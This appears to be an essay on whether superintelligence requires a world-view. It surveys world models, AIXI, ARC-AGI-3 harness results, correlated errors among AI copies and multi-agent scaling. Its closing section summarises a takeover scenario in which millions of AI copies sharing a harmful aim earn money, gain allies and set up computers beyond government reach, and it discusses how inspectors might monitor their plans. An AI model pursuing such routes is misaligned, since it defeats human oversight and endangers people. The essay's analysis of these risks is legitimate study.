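His description of machine taste may also be out of date. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the reviewer asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for readers. The model made a short film in one attempt, which the reviewer found creative, playful and well judged, at about the level of a human expert working with code alone. This is one person's impression of one film. Even if it is right, the model might have judged its work by predicting what people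 would admire, without having any preferences of its own. That would probably be enough for work within an existing tradition, but it is less likely to suffice for something like Warhol's boxes, over which informed critics disagreed.

### What LeCun's machine would contain

Computer scientists who make a similar case usually ask for a world model rather than a full world-view. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent years leading AI research at Meta. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a machine with six parts:

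- A *perception* module estimates the current state of the world.
- A *world model* fills in what perception missed and predicts the results of possible actions.
- A *cost* module scores the predicted states. Designers fix some of its standards, and it learns others.
- An *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- A *short-term memory* keeps track of states and their costs.
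- A *configurator* adjusts the other parts to the task.

LeCun's world model does not try to predict every detail. A driver needs to know where the next car is going, but not how each leaf on a roadside tree will move. The machine therefore turns what it sees into a simpler representation and predicts the next representation:

error = distance between the predicted representation and the actual next one

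A network can trivially reduce the error to zero by representing every situation in the same way. The description that always predicted zero passed a physics test in the same way. To prevent this, designers have to add a condition that forces different situations to have different representations.

LeCun has two main arguments that text alone will not produce such a model. One concerns the amount of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two million bytes per second through the eyes:

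16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, because children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up fully intelligent.

His other argument is that small errors add up. If each token (a word or part of a word) has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, then an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability:

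(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. The calculation is correct, but models can detect and correct their mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra's long proofs would be almost impossible if they couldn't. World models are therefore not needed to keep a long argument on course, though they may be needed for other things.

Physical skill is a better test of LeCun's view. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Astra 29.8%. Anthropic says the new model beat most systems built specifically to control robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly been trained to do. These are the company's own figures, and simulated tasks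 are easier than real ones. Still, such fast improvement at handling objects by a general model counts against the view that these models cannot grasp the physical world.

### Situation perception

In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) go further than LeCun and call the capacity they consider missing a *necessary* basis for superintelligence. They define this capacity as the ability to construct, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. It has three components: predicting in the abstract how a situation might develop, compressing long experience into reusable concepts, and choosing what to try in order to learn more.

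In simplified form, their machine repeats this cycle:

memory = compress(old memory, new observation)

situation = infer(memory, new observation, goal)

forecast = simulate(situation, do(action)), for each possible action

It then acts on the best forecast, compares the result with what it expected and corrects itself. The notation do(action) distinguishes doing something from seeing it happen. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. A system that has learned only which things usually occur together could get this wrong.

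Yuan and Chua suggest five criteria. The machine should keep track of hidden objects, predict the effects of interventions, compare possible futures before acting, remember lessons rather than every detail, and correct its model when a prediction fails. They illustrate the idea with three tests. In the Apple Test, the machine has to predict where a dropped apple will go. In the Game Test, it has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing. In the False-Belief Test, it has to understand that someone who didn't see an object move may look for it in the old place.

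Their argument does not show that superintelligence needs all this. They ran no experiments, and most children pass all three tests, so passing could at most be a requirement for ordinary intelligence. They also say that prediction and memory without active learning would produce an "inert oracle rather than an autonomous agent". That may be true, but even an inert oracle would be superintelligent by most definitions if it answered every scientific question better than any group of experts.

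### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability does not have to belong to a single agent. He thought people imagine a single agent because they model intelligence on a person. He saw AI development as more like an expanding collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, delivers the result and stops.

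To design a new engine, for example, one service could propose designs, a second could simulate them and a third could compare the results with what the customer wanted. Other services would develop new services. The collection could then learn to do anything a general agent can do, and could improve itself, though no part pursued any goal beyond its own task. People would supply the standards of importance by deciding what to ask for, so a service that looked for cancer drugs would not need a theory of human welfare.

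Drexler argues that a service can use broad knowledge for a narrow task, so it may have a rich picture of the world without any lasting plans for it. A superb translator, for example, needs to know about law, cooking and football.

A system without an outlook can do remarkable things, as the economy does. Nobody understands every step in making a pencil, from mining the graphite to mixing the paint, yet pencils are cheap. But an economy relies on people to notice when something in one field matters in another. The unit distance proof connected a question about points in the plane to a distant part of number theory. A geometry service and a number theory service might each have done its own work perfectly without finding that connection. Drexler could add a service that looks for such connections, but it would need to know both fields well and judge which of many possible links was promising.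 That service would have something close to a world-view, at least of mathematics.

Developments since 2019 partly support his view. Companies mostly run their models on bounded tasks, and often divide the work. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 wrote a working prototype of an operating system by coordinating over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. But a single company model with very broad knowledge did the coordinating, rather than a thousand separately designed specialists.

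Whether Drexler's collection would count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect and rules out mere organisations. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to be a collective of millions of running copies, so they might count Drexler's collection as one.

### AIXI and the weighted mixture of all hypotheses

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is the opposite of Drexler's collection. It is a single agent that considers every computable description of its world at once. Each description μ has a weight:

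weight of μ ∝ 2^(−K(μ)) × probability that μ gave to everything observed so far

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average of all the descriptions' predictions.

Suppose that only two descriptions of a lamp are possible. One says that it is on or off at random each second, and takes 3 bits. The other says that it is always on, and takes 5 bits. At the start, the random description has four times the weight of the other, or 80%. Then the lamp is on for five seconds in a row. The random description gave this a probability of 1/32 and the other gave it a probability of 1, so the weights become 11% and 89%. The prediction that the lamp will be on in the next second is:

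0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 94%

Genewein and colleagues rightly call this mixture a "world model". It also does much of what Dreyfus and Quine wanted from a world-view, because every observation changes the weight of every hypothesis and nothing relevant is left out. AIXI has no frame problem because it has unlimited computation and can consider everything.

But the mixture lacks much of what makes up a world-view. Its hypotheses are separate programs, with nothing connecting the "mass" in one to the "mass" in another, and AIXI never has to settle on one account. If Einstein's theory and Lorentz's completed ether theory always made the same predictions, their relative weights would never change. If the program for Lorentz's theory were 20 bits longer, it would always have about a millionth of the weight of Einstein's. AIXI also has no standard of importance except the rewards it receives.

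AIXI also cannot include itself in its picture of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is itself not computable. Genewein and colleagues note that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this by letting agents reason about worlds that contain agents like themselves.

I think the mixture of hypotheses is not a world-view, so the Legg-Hutter score does not require a world-view by definition. A finite machine may still need one in practice, because it cannot store every hypothesis separately and has to reuse parts. If "object" and "force" appear in thousands of its hypotheses, it can learn about them once and apply what it learns to all of those hypotheses. Much of what connects a human world-view is this kind of sharing.

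Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text is a rough but feasible approximation of the ideal predictor, and that AIXI's recipe would add explicit planning to this predictor. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning as weaknesses of current models.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar world

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test nearly identical to the Game Test. A system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. It gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, decide what would count as winning and plan how to get there. Each environment has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced.

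The games in ARC-AGI-3 use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and solving them takes only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful movement. The benchmark therefore tests whether a machine can build a world model from almost nothing, and leaves out nearly everything that a world-view would contribute. The designers also checked that blind search, even with a million random moves, would not get through any level after the first.

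The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. This makes a perfect score hard even for people. They can solve every environment, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

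When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

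Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long histories so the model can keep using them.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
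|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to compare models fairly.

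TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. But its title overstates the harness's role. Sol had similar help in OpenAI's own experiment and still scored only 38.3%, so much of Astra's lead must come from the model, unless the public games are far harder than the private ones. The harness matters because a system that keeps losing its world model can make little use of it.

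Astra's notes show how it modelled the games, using a compact shorthand it invented for positions, rules and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving two mechanisms in order. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs to model a maze and its guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the cycle Yuan and Chua describe.

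A harness can also supply the cycle from outside the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and the researchers reran weak games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the gain for Sol is too large to come only from second attempts. An explicit world model seems to help a great deal, even when it is outside the neural network.

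Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that they don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

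By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and over 97% for Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models. ARC Prize accepts results from either harness on its leaderboard, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Not every capable model scores this high. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the static puzzles of the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

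ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside the games often lacks.

### Do a model's beliefs hang together?

A world-view also has to connect beliefs about the real world. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, such as Tom Cruise's mother, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. GPT-4 had stored many of these facts in only one direction, which makes them more like phone book entries than beliefs.

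Quine's point suggests a harder test, which is to change one belief and see whether related beliefs change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues ran this test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If researchers edit a model to name Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, it should also name Jack as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Across 5,000 such edits, the usual methods of altering a model's weights failed to update related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

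Both studies used models that are now old. More recently, Anthropic's researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude. The result is more encouraging because this one change could alter several related answers at once, though not reliably.

One can also test consistency without knowing the truth. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should then be willing to buy a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, where a ticket pays $1 if that candidate wins. It would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed loss to measure the consistency of language models' forecasts, and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a conspiracy theory can be perfectly consistent and still false.

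### Learning that lasts

The weights of most language models stay fixed after training, so whatever a model learns in a conversation is lost unless it is saved in notes or a summary. In 2025, Chace counted "session-bound" memory among the gaps. Changing the weights after each conversation is risky, because a neural network that learns something new can lose what it learned earlier. Researchers have called this "catastrophic forgetting" since the 1980s.

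The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a good memory of recent work can help a model within a single game. They don't test whether playing that game makes the model better at a new one a month later. Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that lasting changes are harder to make than temporary ones, since models handled a new fact better when it was in the prompt than when researchers had edited it into the model.

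A superintelligence might not need to solve this the way people do. Scientists also rely on notes, since they can't remember every paper they have read. Developers can retrain a model every few months on what has happened since. But notes work only if the model can identify which ones to look up, which is Dreyfus's problem of relevance again. And if a discovery changes the meaning of a thousand older notes, something has to revise them.

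### Forecasting against people

Forecasting real events draws on facts, causes and a sense of what matters, and events provide an answer that nobody can have memorised. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and language models. It uses an average squared error:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

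The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so perfect forecasts score 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

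If the projection is roughly right, models will soon match the best human forecasters on questions of this kind, including many that require a broad picture of politics and economics. That would be good evidence that models connect what they know, however they represent those connections internally. But a tournament only tests forecasts on questions its organisers think to ask, and in 1780 nobody would have thought to ask whether astronomers would find a seventh planet within a year.

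## Whether speed and numbers can replace genius

A machine with no outstanding ideas or judgement might still get outstanding results if it thought very fast, or if a million copies of it worked together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took both possibilities seriously and distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
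- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that chimpanzees can't.

Only the third form resembles genius. But Bostrom also argued that each form could in time build the other two, according to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter. A fast mind could fit centuries of AI research into a few weeks, and a large collective could divide the research among its members. A very clever mind could design faster computers and then copy itself. The three forms therefore have the same "indirect reach", although they differ in "direct reach" because they are good at different tasks.

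Indirect reach is a weak property, though. Bostrom pointed out that present-day humanity has it too, if people can eventually build a superintelligence. The argument also assumes that ordinary minds can design a much better one if they have enough time or numbers. Natural selection is some evidence for this, since it produced human intelligence without any ideas, but it took billions of years.

### What speed can do

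Speed has some advantages over numbers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind also doesn't have to divide its work or explain it to colleagues. The notes suggest it could therefore do nearly everything a comparable group could. It could try, one after another, the different approaches that members of a group may have.

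The main limit on speed is that the rest of the world doesn't get any faster. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people, then thinking *s* times as fast speeds up the whole project by:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even a mind a million times as fast finishes at most twice as soon. Under the definition from Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must be about ten times as fast as the experts. Speed alone cannot achieve this if waiting takes up more than a tenth of the project. This limit is mild in mathematics but severe in medicine. A machine could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, but that requires judgement as well as speed.

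More thinking time also helps less if the thinker keeps returning to the same ideas. Over about 2,100 years, most mathematicians who worked on Euclid's fifth postulate tried to prove it.

### The argument for large numbers

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were above human level. They compare the group to a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. If effective compute grew ten-billion-fold in a decade, then for every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run, which is more than the number of people alive.

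Such a group would have advantages over human organisations. Copying a system also copies everything it has learned, so a group could turn one trained specialist into thousands within hours. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive more or less could. Genewein and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement in which AI systems trade with each other, using prices and auctions to direct the work.

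Large numbers of artificial researchers could also make up for a general slowdown in research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after little more than a year, running 18 times as many artificial researchers would cost the same as running the original number. This estimate is slightly generous because part of the growth comes from spending more on hardware, and without that part it would take nearly two years.

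People in a large organisation vary in talent, whereas a million copies of an average AI system differ only in their instructions, experience and luck. If a talent follows a bell curve, the best of a million people will be nearly five standard deviations above the average. Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence must outperform a human group, and that the group's best work can come from a single outstanding member. The copies might therefore have to outperform a genius without having one among them. One could reply that developers would copy their best system, but then part of the collective's success would come from that system's quality.

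It is uncertain whether more minds produce more great work, even among humans. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that the world now has thousands of times as many trained composers as 18th-century Vienna but not thousands of Mozarts. He reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the scientific community's limited ability to notice and spread good work. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, says each of his experiments was much harder than the last. The first commenter's theory seems to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing progress, and the graphene researcher doubts this.

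The commenter had not published his data, and the two explanations are hard to separate. AI systems that can read every paper might largely solve the problem if it is one of attention. But if discoveries get harder, these systems will face the same difficulty as people, though there will be many more AI researchers than human ones.

### Why a thousand copies may be worth two

Large groups of people often make good estimates because their individual mistakes cancel out. The mistakes of copies may not. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* copies is then as accurate as the average of this many independent minds of the same ability:

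effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 1,000 copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent minds is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. Half the variance of each copy's error is shared by all of them, perhaps because they learned the same mistake from the same text, and averaging can't remove it. Averaging does remove almost all of the other half, which is specific to each copy. The variance therefore falls by about half, as it would if we averaged two independent minds.

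| Correlation of errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a small correlation soon makes further copies nearly worthless for this purpose.

The correlation seems to be high even between models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlation for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

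That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because some of the correlation can come from the events themselves. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens, even though neither made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, which used different questions.

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem because they offer several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where two models both got a question wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the correlation may not go away as models improve.

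*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The vote also gave weak models as much say as strong ones, which would lower its score even if their errors were unrelated. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but cannot pick it out. But if the questions had four options each, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

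### Different training and different roles

An obvious remedy is to make the group's members less alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much this helps. They had teams of up to 30 agents answer questions independently, then revise their answers twice after reading one another's. They calculated an effective team size from the variety of the final answers.

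After discussing their answers, thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an effective size of about 1.2 on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic word problems. When each copy reread only its own answer, the figure for the word problems was about 6, so discussion had made the copies more alike. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% with either method, so the gain apparently came from rereading, not from anything the other copies said.

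Teams that mixed models from three companies did better. The highest effective size they could reach by adding agents rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. Both figures are still far below the equivalent of 30 independent agents.

This measure also treats agreement on the right answer as redundancy, so a team of infallible agents would always have an effective size of one. This probably explains part of the result for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that was right 87% of the time on its own and for which five copies had an effective size of 1.02. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents tended to be right on the same questions, and found a ceiling on that measure too.

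Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Their explanation is that what matters is the number of different sources of evidence, *K*, and not the number of agents. If each new source has a chance α of supplying evidence that is still missing, then:

share of the uncertainty that remains ≤ (1 − α)^K

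With α at 0.3, sixteen separate sources would leave at most 0.3% of the uncertainty, but sixteen copies that amount to only two sources could leave up to 49%. The formula can overstate the benefit of diversity, because it assumes that some source can always supply the missing evidence. If no agent has the necessary idea, α is zero and adding agents does not reduce the uncertainty.

Different roles can help even when the models are the same. Yang and colleagues drew agents from the same pool of three small models and gave them either a shared persona or different ones. With eight agents debating school mathematics problems, different personas raised accuracy from 75.4% to 85.7%. With 16 agents voting, the gain was smaller, from 89.7% to 92.1%. But a persona only changes how a model uses what it knows. If every copy learned the same false theorem, telling one to be a sceptic may not reveal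 the error.

### Division of labour

The calculation about correlated errors applies to copies that answer the same question and pool their answers, not to copies that do different jobs. A thousand copies can translate a thousand documents in the time one copy takes to translate one, even if they all mistranslate the same phrase.

Researchers can also divide up a search. The unit distance conjecture went unrefuted for 80 years partly because hardly anyone tried to disprove it. A thousand copies of an AI might all have thought it was probably true, but a manager could still have told half of them to look for a counterexample. This works even if the copies all share the same judgement, as long as they get different instructions and there is a reliable way to check what they find.

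Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when dividing the work helps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sorts of task, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work, in others the agents discussed it among themselves, and in others they worked separately. Across the kinds of team, average performance changed as follows relative to a single agent:

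| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Using a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, and the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the supplies, though both tasks took almost no effort. It used much of its budget on messages.

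Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. However, they gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less. They were therefore testing whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking helps, whereas a company with a million copies would have far more thinking to divide.

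Other studies did increase the number of agents:

- In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose at first and then fell as teams grew. On logical reasoning tasks it fell from the start, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one. The number of tokens the agents used grew with the square of the team's size.
- *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tried teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks and let them remember earlier tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but three agents sometimes beat five. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, five agents overtook seven after about the fifth task.

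If token use kept growing with the square of the team's size, a million agents would use a trillion times as many tokens as one. A very large group would therefore have to limit who reads what, and the wrong limits could keep a discovery from reaching the agents that need it.

None of these experiments comes close to testing the argument for millions of copies. The teams had at most 30 members, and most of the models were small or are now old. The operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote with over 1,000 subordinate agents suggests that newer models can organise much larger teams, at least for work that is easy to divide. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much more a group of identical models can achieve than its members could separately. They observe that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, since it may just mean giving one general model different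 instructions, and that the gains often come simply from working in parallel.

On this evidence, numbers can best replace genius when a task splits into parts that ordinary ability can handle, or when many attempts are possible and there is a reliable way to recognise a success. Much of engineering and a good deal of science probably fit one of these descriptions. Numbers help least when everyone lacks the same idea. Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 Erdős problems may be an example, since a million failures would have been no better. Numbers also help little when one mind has to hold many facts together. Drexler's separate services, for example, might miss connections between facts.

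### Is better-equipped thinking superior intelligence?

Even if a vast group of ordinary systems could outperform every human organisation, some people would refuse to call it superintelligent. They argue that faster processing, a larger memory and many copies are only better equipment for the same kind of thinking, just as a crane lifts far more than a person but still only lifts. On this view, a superior intelligence would have to do something that people could not do even with unlimited time. People who would call the group superintelligent doubt that such an ability is possible. They say that an expert can explain any result to a motivated learner who has enough time, and that a proof nobody else could ever follow would not be a better proof.

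Running a machine a million times as fast does not make its thinking deeper or wiser if it still makes ordinary mistakes. People who expect superintelligence to be incomprehensible may also overlook familiar faults, such as badly chosen goals, that would do more harm at greater speed and scale.

But "unlimited time" makes the test almost impossible for any machine to pass. Someone with endless paper and patience could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, including a quality superintelligence. By this standard, no program could be superior to a person, however brilliant its results, even though the person following the steps might not understand them. Real learners also have limited time. A mathematician might be able to check any line of a 1.2-million-line proof but die before reaching the end.

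It is also hard to separate intelligence from equipment in people. If Yudkowsky is right that Einstein's brain had the same parts as everyone else's, part of Einstein's advantage may have been like having better equipment, such as being able to hold more of a problem in mind at once. Few people would conclude that he was no more intelligent than others. The performance definitions avoid this problem because they apply to the whole system, including its equipment. Someone who rejects them can reserve the word "intelligent" for new kinds of thinking, but will then need another word to describe a machine that outperforms every research institute in the world.

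### Brilliant and foolish at once

A different objection is that nobody can rank minds on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different result.

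They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight in some areas and mistakes in others that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far above human ability at some things and far below it at others. Schneider calls both savant systems and true superintelligences "hyperintelligent". She warns that people who wait for AI to become just like a human before it becomes superhuman may miss what is happening, because a savant system need not go through that stage.

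By this argument, an image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are intelligent despite being fooled by optical illusions. A high score on an IQ test also does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people. Recent results, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's very uneven scores on the two ARC tests, fit this argument well.

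However, a large enough lead is obvious even without a single scale of intelligence, as it is between humans and chimpanzees. A system that is better than another at everything on a list ranks higher however the items are weighted, and Bostrom's definition requires roughly this kind of lead. Somebody still has to choose the list, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply, but a list of the things people care about is a sensible choice when the question is whether machines can outdo people.

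They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from AI. This prediction is less certain. In March 2026, humans had a very large advantage on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but it was nearly gone by September. Developers look for weaknesses and train models to overcome them, so a particular weakness may not last even if new ones keep appearing. Combining savant systems with different weaknesses could also help, but adding copies of the same savant would not, because they would all have the same gaps.

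### Does the label matter for risk?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Training an advanced AI takes much more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 per second, Moravec's figure for the brain:

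10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 320 million years

That is enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky thought that a population of this size could threaten humanity if its members shared an aim that conflicted with human interests. Without needing genius, they could earn money, gain human allies and set up computers beyond the reach of any government. Their tendency to make the same errors would give humans little protection, because this work is easy to divide among many copies. Copies that tend to make the same choices might even coordinate more easily.

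One reply is that the first human-level systems may be very expensive to run. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, cost roughly $3,000 per task at its highest setting. At that price, giving 300 million copies one task each would cost $900 billion. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. After six years at that rate, the same tasks would cost about $220 million. High prices would therefore delay Karnofsky's scenario more than prevent it, though a delay could give people time to prepare.

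The scenario also requires the copies to share a harmful aim and to pursue it without being stopped. Karnofsky took the aim as given, so his argument is about what such a population could do, not how likely it is to try.

He is probably right that a system does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, but its kind of ability affects which defences would work. Inspectors could understand any plan they read from a human-level system, but would have trouble reading enough of them. They could check a random sample, or use other AI systems to search for suspicious plans. If the plan came from a quality superintelligence, inspectors might read all of it and still not see what it would do.
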